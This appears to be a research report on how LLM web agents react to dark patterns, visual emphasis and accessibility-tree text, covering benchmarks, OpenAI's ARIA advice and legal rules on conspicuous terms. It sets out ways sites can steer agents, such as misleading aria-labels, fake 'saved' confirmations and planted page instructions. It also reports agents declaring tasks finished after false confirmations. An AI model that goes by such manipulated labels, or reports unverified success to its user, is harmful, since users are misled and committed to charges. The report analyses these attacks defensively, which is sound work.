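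The 11.7-point increase is far larger than the increase from greying the alternatives when people answered cookie banners, but the choices were different. An agent choosing among several similar laptops may have little reason to prefer any of them, so a small push can decide which one it picks.

Even these agents seem to have relied heavily on text. Blurring an item's picture rarely reduced its clicks, but blurring the whole card, including the text, reduced them in nearly every case. Yu and colleagues didn't test an agent that reads an accessibility tree. Such an agent would receive the full text despite the blur, but not the orange background.

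Their items were ordinary products, hotels and news stories. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of an actual dark pattern. They built TrickyArena, a set of four made-up websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. One was a pop-up for a free trial that eventually charges the user, with a button for accepting and the option to refuse behind "More options". In one version they turned "More options" into a grey link. In another they enlarged the accept button and moved it to the top.

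They ran each version three times with six agents, all using GPT-4o. Averaged over the two versions, no agent became more likely to accept the trial. Browser Use and Skyvern accepted it as often as before. DoBrowser, a commercial browser extension, stopped accepting it but also stopped completing the task. The other three agents had failed the task every time and never accepted the trial, so their results are little evidence about the effect of the styling.

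Six runs per agent are enough to detect only a large effect. If Browser Use and Skyvern already accepted nearly every time, their acceptance rates also had little room to rise. The changes may not have been purely visual, since a new link or button order could appear in the accessibility tree.

Changes to the pop-up's code had more effect on Browser Use. Ersoy and colleagues replaced the pop-up's text with images of the same text, removed its ARIA attributes, or rebuilt it with a different library of interface components. Browser Use then fell for the pop-up about 42% less often, but its task completion rate dropped by 83%. It probably had trouble working out what the buttons did.

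### Why the failure rates for visual tricks differ so much

Three other studies tested agents on several kinds of dark pattern and also tested people.

*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to add nine types of dark pattern to 55 live shopping, travel and media websites. It tested five agents on 313 tasks and 29 people on a sample of those tasks. One type was false hierarchy, such as a subscription offer in the site's main button style beside a plainer "No thanks". The people and four of the agents avoided it every time, and OpenAI's agent avoided it 95.2% of the time.

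Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave six agents one task for each of 16 dark patterns. One task used the visual arrangement of options to favour a particular choice. All six agents avoided the favoured choice, as did 90.9% of people working alone. But the agents rarely mentioned manipulation in their written reasoning, and they often took the first or cheapest option. An agent that habitually picks the cheapest option would resist a bright button for an expensive product without noticing the manipulation.

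*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, agents fell for between 47.4% and 65.6% of the patterns in a category called misdirection, compared with 23.3% for people. All these agents received screenshots.

The table compares the nearest category in each study to visual emphasis.

| Study | Category | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
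|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | False hierarchy | 0–4.8% of trials | 0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Visual choice architecture | None of six | 9.1% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Misdirection | 47.4–65.6% of trials | 23.3% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Interface interference | 12.6–70.3% of trials | Not tested |

The high rates come from broad categories that cover more than visual emphasis. Misdirection includes contrasting colours and button sizes, but also double negatives and wording that makes people feel guilty. In TrickyArena, 13 of the 14 dark patterns count as interface interference, including a sponsored product at the top of the search results and data-sharing settings that are on by default. The overall failure rate for interface interference (41.7%) is therefore almost the same as the rate for all patterns (41.1%), and is weak evidence about the effect of colour.

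*SusBench* reports trick wording and preselected options separately, and agents found both much harder to avoid than false hierarchy. Depending on the agent, they avoided trick wording in 34.1% to 52.3% of trials and preselected options in 13.3% to 36.7%. People avoided them less than half the time. If broad categories combine these patterns with bright buttons, the wording and preselected options could account for most of the failures.

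In an example from Cuvin and colleagues, a website asked whether the user would "oppose not allowing" it to share personal information. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive and correctly worked out that "yes" would allow sharing, but still chose "yes" while trying to refuse. The deception relied on the question's wording and did not depend on the page's appearance.

The near-perfect results for false hierarchy don't show that colour has no influence. In the subscription example, a user who had asked only for a product would normally want the agent to decline, so the agent had a reason to choose "No thanks" whatever its colour. Guo and colleagues didn't test a version in which the two buttons looked alike, and with avoidance already at or near 100%, making them alike could have raised it almost no further. The agent's reason to decline may explain why these results differ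 so much from those of Yu and colleagues, whose agents chose among items that could all have been acceptable.

Differences in ability also distort the rates. In TrickyArena, Agent-E and the two agents from the academic projects WebArena and VisualWebArena fell for the fewest dark patterns, but they also completed the fewest tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which one of these agents failed its task and also avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent stopped or got stuck before the dark pattern could take effect.

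*DECEPTICON* deals with part of this problem by providing a copy of each generated page without the dark pattern. On these copies, the main agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never took the action that the pattern promoted. The comparison shows that dark patterns caused the failures, but not which part of each pattern was responsible, because removing a pattern removes its wording and defaults as well as its colours.

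### Giving the same model text or screenshots

Cuvin and colleagues also ran one open model, GLM-4.5V, with three kinds of input: the accessibility tree, screenshots with labels on the usable elements, or only the coordinates of clickable elements.

| Input | Completed the task | Fell for the dark pattern | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 41.7% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
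| Labelled screenshots | 46.7% | 65.0% | 11.7% |

A row can add up to more than 100%, because an agent can complete a task and fall for the dark pattern in the same run, for example by buying the right bouquet along with an unwanted vase.

The model fell for dark patterns least often with the coordinates, but only because it could hardly do anything with that input. The other two rows are more informative. The model fell for dark patterns 20 points less often with the tree, and Cuvin and colleagues suggest that screenshots supply visual cues that some patterns exploit.

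That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 20 points suggest. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one in 60, so the comparison probably rests on 60 tasks, with the model falling for the dark pattern in 27 of them with the tree and 39 with screenshots. It also failed more often with the tree. If a failure means that it neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern, which fits the totals, it got further than that in 44 tasks with the tree and 53 with screenshots. The calculation for those tasks is:

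```
Accessibility tree:    27 / 44 ≈ 61%
Labelled screenshots:  39 / 53 ≈ 74%
```

The gap is now about 12 points, which could easily be due to chance with so few tasks.

Visual tricks are also unlikely to explain all of the original gap. In another run with labelled screenshots, apparently on the same 60 tasks, GLM-4.5V fell for 8 of the 16 misdirection patterns. Avoiding all eight would have lowered its overall rate by 13 points, which is less than the 20-point gap, and some of the eight probably relied on wording that the tree would preserve.

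TrickyArena offers a similar comparison between WebArena's agent, which reads text, and VisualWebArena's, which extends the same code to use images as well. Both ran on GPT-4o, and each completed 30.8% of tasks on pages without dark patterns. When a page had one dark pattern, the text-reading agent fell for it 14.9% of the time and the agent with images 31.4%. Because the agents did equally well on the ordinary tasks, a difference in basic ability is a less likely explanation for this gap than in most such comparisons. The rates for interface interference were 14.8% and 33.7%, but that category includes nearly every pattern on the sites.

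Turning on vision made Browser Use more susceptible to dark patterns and DoBrowser less susceptible, and both agents completed fewer tasks with it on. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions planted in the text of a page, which need no visual emphasis to work. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, they found only very small differences in success between screenshots, accessibility trees and HTML.

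*SusBench* tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two agents. Browser Use gave it screenshots and a list of HTML elements, while Anthropic's agent gave it only screenshots. The table shows how often each agent and human participants avoided some of the dark patterns.

| Dark pattern | Screenshots and HTML | Screenshots only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pop-up advert | 93.1% | 65.5% | 86.2% |
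| Disguised advert | 46.7% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Preselection | 33.3% | 18.8% | 44.1% |
| Trick wording | 52.3% | 34.1% | 46.7% |

None of the differences between the two agents is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the agents' software also differed in other ways. But recordings of the agents suggest a reason for the two largest differences.

Many of the pop-up adverts had a close button that was hard to see. On the UPS website, people and the agents that received only screenshots had to find a faint button in the corner of an image. Browser Use found the button in the page's HTML and drew a box around it in the screenshot, so the model could identify it more easily.

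The disguised adverts had the opposite result. On the Starbucks site, a fake button with the word "Advertisement" in small letters above it appeared near the real checkout button. Browser Use drew a box around the fake button to mark it as a usable element, but left the word outside the box. The word was still in the model's screenshot, but Guo and colleagues think the marking may have led the model to treat the advert as part of the site.

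Missing layout information can also lead an agent to click something a person couldn't. Ersoy and colleagues asked Browser Use, with vision turned off, for the first sentence of a news article. It ignored a political advert at the top of the page when that was the only dark pattern. When the site also had three patterns that opened pop-ups, Browser Use clicked the advert's "donate now" button behind the open pop-ups. The researchers suggest that the software may have dropped the information that a pop-up was open, or that the extra HTML may have confused the model.

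### Ordinary tasks on altered websites

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark that compares agents' performance on normal and altered versions of seven self-hosted websites. In each of its 519 pairs of tasks, an agent follows the same instruction once on the unmodified site and once after a change, such as a misleading extra record, a temporary server error or a button that doesn't respond to a click. The researchers apply the same test for success both times, checking what the agent changed in the site's stored data and ignoring its own report of success.

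The changes lowered the pass rates of six text-reading agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points (range 17.9 to 27.6). On average, the agents failed 49.4% of the tasks they had passed on the unmodified site. This figure probably overstates the effect, because an agent's output varies between runs and the agents would have failed some of those tasks on a second attempt even without the changes.

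People coped better than the agents. On a subset of 140 tasks, their pass rate fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt, from 76.4% to 66.4%, and by 5.7 points when they repeated the same task straight afterwards. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents' averages cover all 519 tasks, but the gap is probably too wide for the choice of tasks to explain all of it.

The researchers also ran three of the models with screenshots alone. On the unmodified sites, these agents had pass rates 21 to 51 percentage points lower than text-reading agents with the same models. The table gives the pass rate before and after the change, and the drop in percentage points and as a share of the starting rate.

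| Model | Text | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% to 44.5% (27.6 points, 38%) | 28.1% to 13.1% (15.0 points, 53%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% to 35.1% (26.2 points, 43%) | 10.2% to 5.6% (4.6 points, 45%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% to 31.6% (22.9 points, 42%) | 33.7% to 15.8% (17.9 points, 53%) |

The text-reading agents lost more percentage points with every model, but the screenshot agents lost a larger share of their original success rate. GPT-5.4 with screenshots lost only 4.6 points because it had originally passed only about a tenth of the tasks. Comparing only the percentage-point drops would therefore confuse how easily an agent goes wrong with how well it can operate a website.

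The two groups also ran on different software, Browser Use for text and BrowserGym for screenshots, so the form of the input wasn't the only difference. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified for text-reading agents, the agent ended the task with a required change missing. The screenshot agents more often got stuck, usually by repeating the same action.

BreakingWeb can't measure what text-reading agents lose by missing colour and size, because its rules require every change to leave evidence in the DOM, in the server's response or in the contents of a form. The benchmark was not built to cover, for example, a warning that is noticeable only because it is red.

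### False "Saved" messages

One group of changes in BreakingWeb deceives agents without any visual emphasis. When the agent submits a form, the website receives a response that appears to confirm success, but the server has changed nothing. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the request, received the false confirmation and ended the task at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the unmodified site.

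The accessibility tree might contain a line like this after the agent submits the form:

```
- status [ref=e9]: Your return has been submitted
```

The false success message has the same wording as a real one and could look identical in a screenshot, so the agent has to reopen the order and check whether its status has changed.

The six text-reading agents failed 70% of their runs with false confirmations, with individual rates from 62% to 94%. The false confirmations did not cause all of those failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites. But in tests that mainly required checking the result of an action, the agents' pass rates dropped by 25.4 to 39.4 percentage points. People's first-attempt pass rate dropped by 10.0 points, to 85.0%.

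The researchers treat these messages as faults like those on real websites, but a dishonest site could produce them on purpose. For instance, it could confirm that a subscription was cancelled and keep charging for it. An agent that ended the task there would tell its user that the subscription was cancelled. When text-reading agents declared a run finished on BreakingWeb's altered sites, they had failed in 54% to 85% of those runs, depending on the agent.

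## OpenAI's advice that websites label their elements for its browser

An honest site can use words and code to give AI agents the emphasis that people get from colour. In October 2025 OpenAI asked site owners to do something similar for Atlas, its web browser with ChatGPT built in, by adding ARIA attributes, the labels and roles that developers write for screen readers. The advice covered buttons and menus, not warnings. Developers can also mark a warning as important in code, but some of these markings never reach the agent, and a dishonest site can use the same methods to promote the option it prefers.

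### The advice and the end of Atlas

OpenAI made the suggestion in one sentence of its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), and gave the details on a help page, *Publishers and Developers*. Atlas used ARIA "to interpret page structure and interactive elements", so OpenAI advised developers to add descriptive roles, labels and states to elements such as buttons, menus and forms. The advice does not cover a red box around a sentence about refunds, so a developer who followed it exactly would label the "Pay" button and leave the box unchanged.

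The agent in Atlas probably received screenshots as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a version of the same agent that ran in a remote browser and used screenshots to find and click buttons.

Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI planned to announce its closure on 9 July 2026 and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. OpenAI has also retired ChatGPT agent, whose work has moved to other parts of ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

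In its current guide for developers, OpenAI says its models decide what to do from screenshots "and other tool results". For GPT-6 Astra, it recommends letting the model write code that operates the browser, for example through Playwright. Such code can also read the DOM. An earlier version of the guide, *Computer use*, said OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 and later models to work well this way. The current guide doesn't mention ARIA, but a model could still receive the labels through code that reads the page.

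OpenAI now offers site owners a different way to help its agents. On 25 August 2026, it added "site tools" to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser*. These tools use WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website give an agent ready-made functions, such as one that updates a shopping cart. The article quotes OpenAI as saying it wants to stop "leaving agents to guess their way through your UI".

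Google's advice covers more kinds of agent. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Kulikowski and More explain that an agent with a screenshot can use colour and size to judge importance, and will probably treat a big "Delete" button with more caution than a small "Help" link. The accessibility tree leaves that styling out. They say modern agents combine the two, but a site owner can't tell which kind of agent will visit, so an important warning should be clear in both the screenshot and the tree.

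### A refund warning in code

Suppose that a ticket site puts its refund terms in a red box just above the payment button:

```html
<p>We will email your tickets after payment.</p>
<p class="r1">This purchase is non-refundable.</p>
<p>Doors open at 7 pm.</p>
<button>Pay €120</button>
```

The stylesheet makes the box red with white text:

```css
.r1 { background: #b3261e; color: white; padding: 16px; }
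```

In Playwright's snapshot format, an agent would receive roughly this:

```
- paragraph [ref=e3]: We will email your tickets after payment.
- paragraph [ref=e4]: This purchase is non-refundable.
- paragraph [ref=e5]: Doors open at 7 pm.
- button "Pay €120" [ref=e6]
```

The refund terms now look no more important than the opening time. The developer could keep the red and add a heading, the word "Warning" and a link between the sentence and the button:

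```html
<p>We will email your tickets after payment.</p>
<h2 class="r1">Warning: no refunds</h2>
<p class="r1" id="refunds">This purchase is non-refundable.</p>
<p>Doors open at 7 pm.</p>
<button aria-describedby="refunds">Pay €120</button>
```

The snapshot would become:

```
- paragraph [ref=e3]: We will email your tickets after payment.
- heading "Warning: no refunds" [level=2] [ref=e4]
- paragraph [ref=e5]: This purchase is non-refundable.
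- paragraph [ref=e6]: Doors open at 7 pm.
- button "Pay €120" [ref=e7]
```

The word "Warning" is the most dependable addition, because any copy of the page that keeps its text keeps the word. The heading sets the warning apart from ordinary paragraphs, and its level shows its rank, but some agent software discards the level. For example, code for the WebArena benchmark hosted on Hugging Face has `level` on its list of properties to ignore, so a model using it would receive a heading with no indication of whether it was a main title or a minor one.

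The attribute `aria-describedby` makes the refund sentence the button's description. The accessibility tree stores this description separately from the button's name, as MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains. A screen reader can then read the sentence aloud when someone reaches the button. But the snapshot format has no place for a description on the button's line, so the model receives the sentence and the button without the connection between them.

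Changing the button's visible text avoids this problem:

```
- button "Pay €120 (non-refundable)" [ref=e7]
```

Sighted people, screen-reader users and agents all get this label. An agent would get it even if its software kept only the page's clickable elements and dropped the heading and the paragraph.

HTML also has an element for importance, `strong`. Putting one `strong` inside another raises the importance further, as the example in W3C's archived reference page *Elements/strong* does with the word "Warning". In practice, screen reader users learn that the text is important mostly from the word itself. In *em and strong are not announced by screen readers*, Judis says he learned that screen readers don't announce `strong` after years of recommending it, and confirmed this with a quick test on his Mac.

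MDN's *ARIA* reserves the role `alert` for urgent messages that appear while someone is using the page, such as a notice that their session is about to expire. If the alert is already there when the page loads, screen readers don't announce it, according to W3C's *Alert Pattern*. The red refund box is there from the start, so adding the role would do little for blind visitors, although an agent's snapshot would list the box as an `alert` instead of a paragraph. The role would work for both blind visitors and agents if the box appeared only after the visitor picked a non-refundable ticket.

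If developers use the alert role everywhere so that agents notice everything, it will probably become a weaker signal for agents, as it does for people who use screen readers. In OZeWAI's *Polite is Often Better Than Being Alerted*, a screen-reader user complains about sites that put "Alert" before routine feedback.

### The rule on colour alone

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines already restrict the use of colour, but the first version of the red box would probably comply. Under W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)*, a page must not use colour as its only visual means of conveying information, indicating an action, prompting a response or distinguishing an element. The box conveys its information in words. W3C also counts a difference in lightness as a second visual cue if the contrast ratio is at least 3 to 1, and this red has a ratio of about 6.5 to 1 with a white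 page.

The rule makes more difference where the colour is the information. Imagine a price list in which red prices are non-refundable and black ones are refundable, with no other mark. A text-reading agent would receive only the prices:

```
- cell "€120"
- cell "€150"
```

To comply, the site would have to add another visible cue. If it wrote "no refunds" beside the red prices, the agent would receive those words. A thick border around the prices could also satisfy the rule, but the agent would still receive only the two prices. W3C states that this rule protects sighted people who can't distinguish certain colours, and that other rules cover assistive software.

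One of those is in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.3.1 Info and Relationships (Level A)*. It requires sites to provide, in text or in a form software can read, any information, structure and relationships they show through presentation. W3C's examples include words that have special status because they are bold or underlined, so a strict reading could cover the emphasis on the refund terms. But W3C lists marking such words with `strong` as one way to comply, and a screen-reader user might never hear that emphasis.

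The second rule doesn't require sites to expose colour values, because W3C considers the value alone an inadequate substitute for what the colour conveys. The same reasoning applies to snapshots that include computed styles. An agent that receives `background=#b3261e` can tell that the box is red, but it still has to work out what the red is meant to convey.

### What accessibility specialists objected to

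In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (October 2025), Adrian Roselli predicted that the advice would make the web worse. Marketers have stuffed the text descriptions of images with search keywords for decades, and he expected them to do the same with ARIA. In his invented example, an attribute meant to describe an element's role reads "FREE no-cost free cheap free mouthwash lids". He also expected developers to add redundant or wrong roles, which screen-reader users would have to listen to along with the keywords.

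Roselli had already seen keyword stuffing in `aria-label`, so the practice doesn't depend on AI agents. OpenAI also gave marketers less reason for it than he implies, because it promised that ChatGPT would interact with a labelled site more accurately, not that the site would rank higher in search results. But people who sell search rankings may ignore that distinction, and keyword stuffing would harm blind users just as much. His complaint about years of accessibility failures in ChatGPT's own interface is a reason to doubt OpenAI's expertise, but it has little bearing on whether the labels help agents.

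In HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first*, Steve Faulkner objected that, because of what the advice left out, a reader could conclude that ChatGPT didn't recognise ordinary HTML. An HTML `<button>` has the role of button without any ARIA. When he asked ChatGPT how to code for Atlas, it gave him better advice than OpenAI had. Kulikowski and More put standard HTML elements first, as he wanted, with ARIA roles only where a developer can't use those elements.

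In *Read Me First*, the introduction to its guide on using ARIA, W3C warns that "No ARIA is better than Bad ARIA" and calls a role a promise. Adding `role="button"` to a plain block of text makes software report a button, but the developer still has to write the code that makes it respond to the keyboard. OpenAI's paragraph doesn't include this warning, though it tells developers to follow ARIA best practices, and they would find the warning if they looked those up in W3C's guide.

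### Labels on a dishonest site

Roselli worried about spam and Faulkner about clumsy code, but a site could also use labels to steer agents on purpose. Take a cookie banner with two plain, matching buttons:

```html
<button>Accept</button>
<button aria-label="Limited site, checkout may fail">Decline</button>
```

A person sees "Accept" and "Decline". The agent's snapshot has a different second option:

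```
- button "Accept" [ref=e4]
- button "Limited site, checkout may fail" [ref=e5]
```

W3C compares this use of ARIA to a cloak because the label covers the text underneath. Adding a misleading label takes as little effort as turning a button blue and is harder for sighted people to notice, though a blind visitor would get the same label as the agent.

A program could catch this trick by comparing each button's visible text with its accessible name. The same check would be less likely to catch a heading such as "Important: accept cookies to continue", because its visible text and accessible name match. Marking an option as important in code, like giving it a bright colour, therefore doesn't show that the option is good for the user.

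An agent can still learn from such labels if it considers who benefits from them. A shop has little reason to claim falsely that a ticket is non-refundable, since this may put buyers off. But it loses nothing by marking its most expensive ticket "Recommended", and may increase its sales. The agent can't tell these kinds of label apart by the word "Warning" alone, because "Warning: declining may break checkout" also serves the site. It would have to judge the content of each message. A model that does this well could give the refund terms more weight than the recommendation, even if both were headings of the same level.

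Developers can also limit what any label can do. OpenAI tells them to treat everything on the screen as untrusted, and says page text can't grant permission or override the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* applies a similar limit to site tools, and says ChatGPT asks the user before it makes a purchase or deletes data. Under these rules, a label can make an agent more cautious but can't authorise it to pay.

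WebMCP has a label of this kind, `consequentialHint: true`. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to set it on any function that books travel, transfers money or does something else that is hard to undo, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. If a site sets it on a search function, the user has to answer an unnecessary question. If a dishonest shop leaves it off a purchase, ChatGPT should still ask because of its own rule. However, the shop could set the hint on the function for cancelling a subscription and leave it off the one for pausing it. This would be a small case of obstruction, because cancelling would take an extra step.

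Asking the user also helps only if the question includes the right facts. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser that could not take payments at launch. It lists what users should check before they confirm an action, including the website, item, date and price, but not the refund terms. A user could check everything on the list and still unknowingly commit to a non-refundable booking, unless the agent had read the warning and mentioned it.

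## Legal rules on what counts as conspicuous

If an agent books a non-refundable hotel room without telling its user the refund terms, whether those terms are binding can depend on how prominently the site presented them. Some contract terms bind a buyer, and some consents count, only if they were prominent enough, and most of these rules judge prominence by whether a person would have noticed. One American law on software contracts, adopted by only two states, has a separate test for automated agents, but a term can pass it without standing out from the surrounding text.

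### The reasonable person in American contract law

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that American states enact in their own versions. It requires certain terms to be "conspicuous". *New Law Amends the Uniform Commercial Code to Accommodate Emerging Technologies* (Sullivan, 2024) gives warranty disclaimers as the best-known example. If one of these terms isn't conspicuous, a court can strike out the term or the whole contract, according to Cadwalader's *On Being Conspicuous*.

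The New York State Senate's *Section 1-201 General Definitions* currently defines a term as conspicuous if "a reasonable person against which it is to operate ought to have noticed it". Courts decide this based on all the circumstances. The code's definition of "person" covers companies and other legal entities but doesn't mention software.

The standard text used to give examples based on print, such as a heading in capitals or words in a contrasting colour. Before 2001 it also treated any term in a telegram as conspicuous (Weise, 2025), probably because telegrams were short and their single kind of type didn't let the sender emphasise one term over another. An accessibility tree also has no type sizes or colours, but it can run to thousands of tokens, so there is less reason to assume its reader noticed everything.

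Amendments in 2022 removed the remaining examples from the definition and put a longer list of factors in the official comment. Not every state has followed, and the 2024 text from the Utah Legislature (2024) keeps the older list. The new factors are:

- contrast with the surrounding text
- placement, such as near the point where the person agrees
- the wording, size and colour of any link to the term
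- the effort needed to reach the term
- whether the person has to agree to the term separately
- whether the heading is misleading

Most of these factors, apart from size and colour, can also affect a text-reading agent. For instance, a "Warranty" heading above a paragraph that disclaims a warranty could mislead an agent as easily as it could mislead a person.

For standard-form contracts, the comment lets courts consider "the range of likely equipment and settings" that typical customers use. A lawyer could argue that AI agents belong in that range once enough customers shop with them. If a court agreed, a seller who knew its customers used agents might be unable to rely on red type alone. The comment doesn't mention agents, so this would be a new use of it.

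### A separate test for electronic agents

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which covers software licences, access to online information and similar contracts, mentions electronic agents. Virginia's version was still in the state code in June 2026. Its *§ 59.1-501.2. Definitions* defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts on a person's behalf without an individual reviewing the action at the time.

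The act keeps the reasonable-person test and adds another for electronic records "intended to evoke a response by an electronic agent". A term in such a record is conspicuous if its form lets a "reasonably configured" agent take it into account or respond to it without a human reviewing the record. A term is also conspicuous to a person or an agent if that person or agent cannot proceed without taking action on it.

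A term is conspicuous to a person if the person ought to have noticed it, but an agent only has to be able to take it into account. In 2000, when Virginia and Maryland adopted the act, meeting the agent test might have required a specially coded field. Current language models can interpret ordinary sentences, so almost any readable text might now qualify, even deep in a long page.

Much would depend on what "reasonably configured" means, which the definition doesn't settle. If an agent's software deletes a fee notice because the notice seems unrelated to the user's task, the seller could argue that a reasonable configuration would have kept it. The buyer could reply that developers commonly trim pages and that the seller should have put the fee in the button's label.

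The rule for electronic agents may not apply to many of today's AI agents. Most web pages are meant mainly for people, so a court might decide that they aren't records intended for an electronic agent. And if an agent asks its user before paying, as OpenAI says ChatGPT does, an individual has reviewed the purchase. The reasonable-person test might then apply, although the user may have read only the agent's summary and never seen the page.

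The American Library Association's *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003) reports that the state law commissioners who wrote UCITA stopped funding its promotion in August 2003, after failing to win the American Bar Association's approval. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont had passed laws to shield their residents from it. The library association, consumer groups and insurers opposed the act, but the association's announcement doesn't single out the test for agents, so the act's political failure is little evidence against that test.

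### The Federal Trade Commission's standard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, uses the phrase "clear and conspicuous". According to Cadwalader's lawyers, this has traditionally been a higher standard than the UCC's, and a business that fails to meet it when required commits a deceptive practice.

One current definition of "clear and conspicuous" is in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 464.1*, it requires a disclosure to be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A visual disclosure must stand out through features such as its size, contrast and location. On a website, a disclosure must also be "unavoidable". Public Citizen's *The FTC's Unavoidable Clear and Conspicuous Standard* reports that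 the FTC used the same word in its guidance on endorsements, where it explained that a disclosure is avoidable if people can miss it by not clicking a link.

The fees rule also requires sellers who advertise a price to show the total price, including mandatory fees, more prominently than any other price except the final amount due. A separate provision forbids sellers from misrepresenting whether a fee is refundable.

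In older guidance, the FTC (2013) advised advertisers to put a limitation into the claim itself where practical, instead of disclosing it separately. The earlier button label "Pay €120 (non-refundable)" does this. Such advice would help text-reading agents more than a rule about type size.

The FTC's rules for subscriptions are less settled. A federal appeals court struck down its 2024 "click to cancel" rule, and in March 2026 the agency began asking for comments on what should replace it, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Regulatory Oversight expects clear and conspicuous disclosure to remain central (*FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026).

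### Privacy choices in California and Europe

Privacy rules deal more with the balance between two options than with the prominence of one notice. California's current regulations, published by its privacy agency (CPPA, 2026) and in effect since 1 January 2026, require "symmetry in choice", meaning the more private option can't take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one.

The regulations give examples that closely match the banners in Farronato and colleagues' experiment. A choice isn't symmetrical if the "yes" button is "larger in size or in a more eye-catching color" than the "no" button, which would rule out the greyed banner. A choice between only "Accept All" and "Preferences" isn't symmetrical either, which would rule out the hidden-reject banner. The regulations treat both as failures of symmetry, although greying had a much smaller measured effect than hiding the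 reject option. They also prohibit double negatives and don't count closing a consent pop-up as consent.

Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The business's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. The agency has acted on the symmetry rule. *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt Out Rights* (2026) says the problem with the company PlayOn's cookie banner was nearly identical to the "Accept All" example.

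European regulators are more cautious about colour. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy authorities. In its *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023), they agreed that they couldn't impose a general standard for colour or contrast and would judge each banner individually. Their one example of a manifestly misleading button has so little contrast that its text is "unreadable to virtually any user".

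The pale Decline button in the earlier calculation has a contrast ratio of 2.4 to 1, which makes it hard to read but far from unreadable. It would fail California's symmetry rule, but in Europe the outcome would depend on the rest of the banner.

European authorities are stricter about links. They consider consent invalid if the only alternative to accepting is a link inside a paragraph, without enough visual support to draw an average user's attention. The decline link in Berens and colleagues' experiment fits that description. A vast majority of the authorities also considered it an infringement to offer an accept button with no way to refuse on the same screen.

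These positions are a minimum, and national rules can be stricter. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (February 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date of the European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which could change the rules on online design more broadly.

### One fee notice in two versions

Suppose that an American site sells a concert ticket for $80 plus a mandatory $15 fee. In the first version, the total appears in large red type, but the code marks it as an ordinary paragraph. An agent would receive roughly this:

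```
- paragraph [ref=e3]: Ticket $80
- paragraph [ref=e4]: Total $95, including a $15 service fee
- paragraph [ref=e5]: Doors open at 7 pm.
- button "Buy ticket" [ref=e6]
```

In the second version, the total is in tiny pale grey type. The code marks it as a main heading, and an `aria-label` adds the price to the button's name, though people still see only "Buy ticket":

```
- paragraph [ref=e3]: Ticket $80
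- heading "Total $95, including a $15 service fee" [level=1] [ref=e4]
- paragraph [ref=e5]: Doors open at 7 pm.
- button "Buy ticket for $95" [ref=e6]
```

Only the FTC's fees rule would apply directly to this ticket. The table also shows the probable results if the two contract-law tests applied to the fee.

| Test | Red on screen, plain in code | Faint on screen, marked in code |
|---|---|---|
| UCC, reasonable person | Conspicuous | Not conspicuous |
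| UCITA, electronic agent | Conspicuous | Conspicuous |
| FTC fees rule | Complies | Doesn't comply |

The first version passes all three tests, although the agent receives none of the emphasis. It passes even the test written for agents, because the agent can read the plain sentence. The seller would fail that test only if the notice were missing from the agent's input, for example because the red text was an image without a description. The seller could then argue that a reasonably configured agent would also have taken a screenshot.

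The second version fails any legal test based on what people notice. A seller couldn't defend the faint print by pointing to the heading in the code, even if every agent reported the fee correctly.

A required checkbox labelled "I agree to pay a $15 service fee" would do better in both versions. It would meet UCITA's test for terms that block progress, and under the UCC's comment, separate agreement is generally enough. But an agent might tick the box to finish its task and not tell its user, much as agents accepted cookies to get past a banner.

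The privacy rules would cover the site's cookie banner, but they are harder to apply when an agent responds to it. Suppose Accept is bright and Decline is grey, and an agent that reads the page as text clicks Accept without receiving the colours. The business could argue that it didn't obtain the agreement "through" a dark pattern. The user could answer that the banner wasn't symmetrical and so was never a valid way of asking for agreement.

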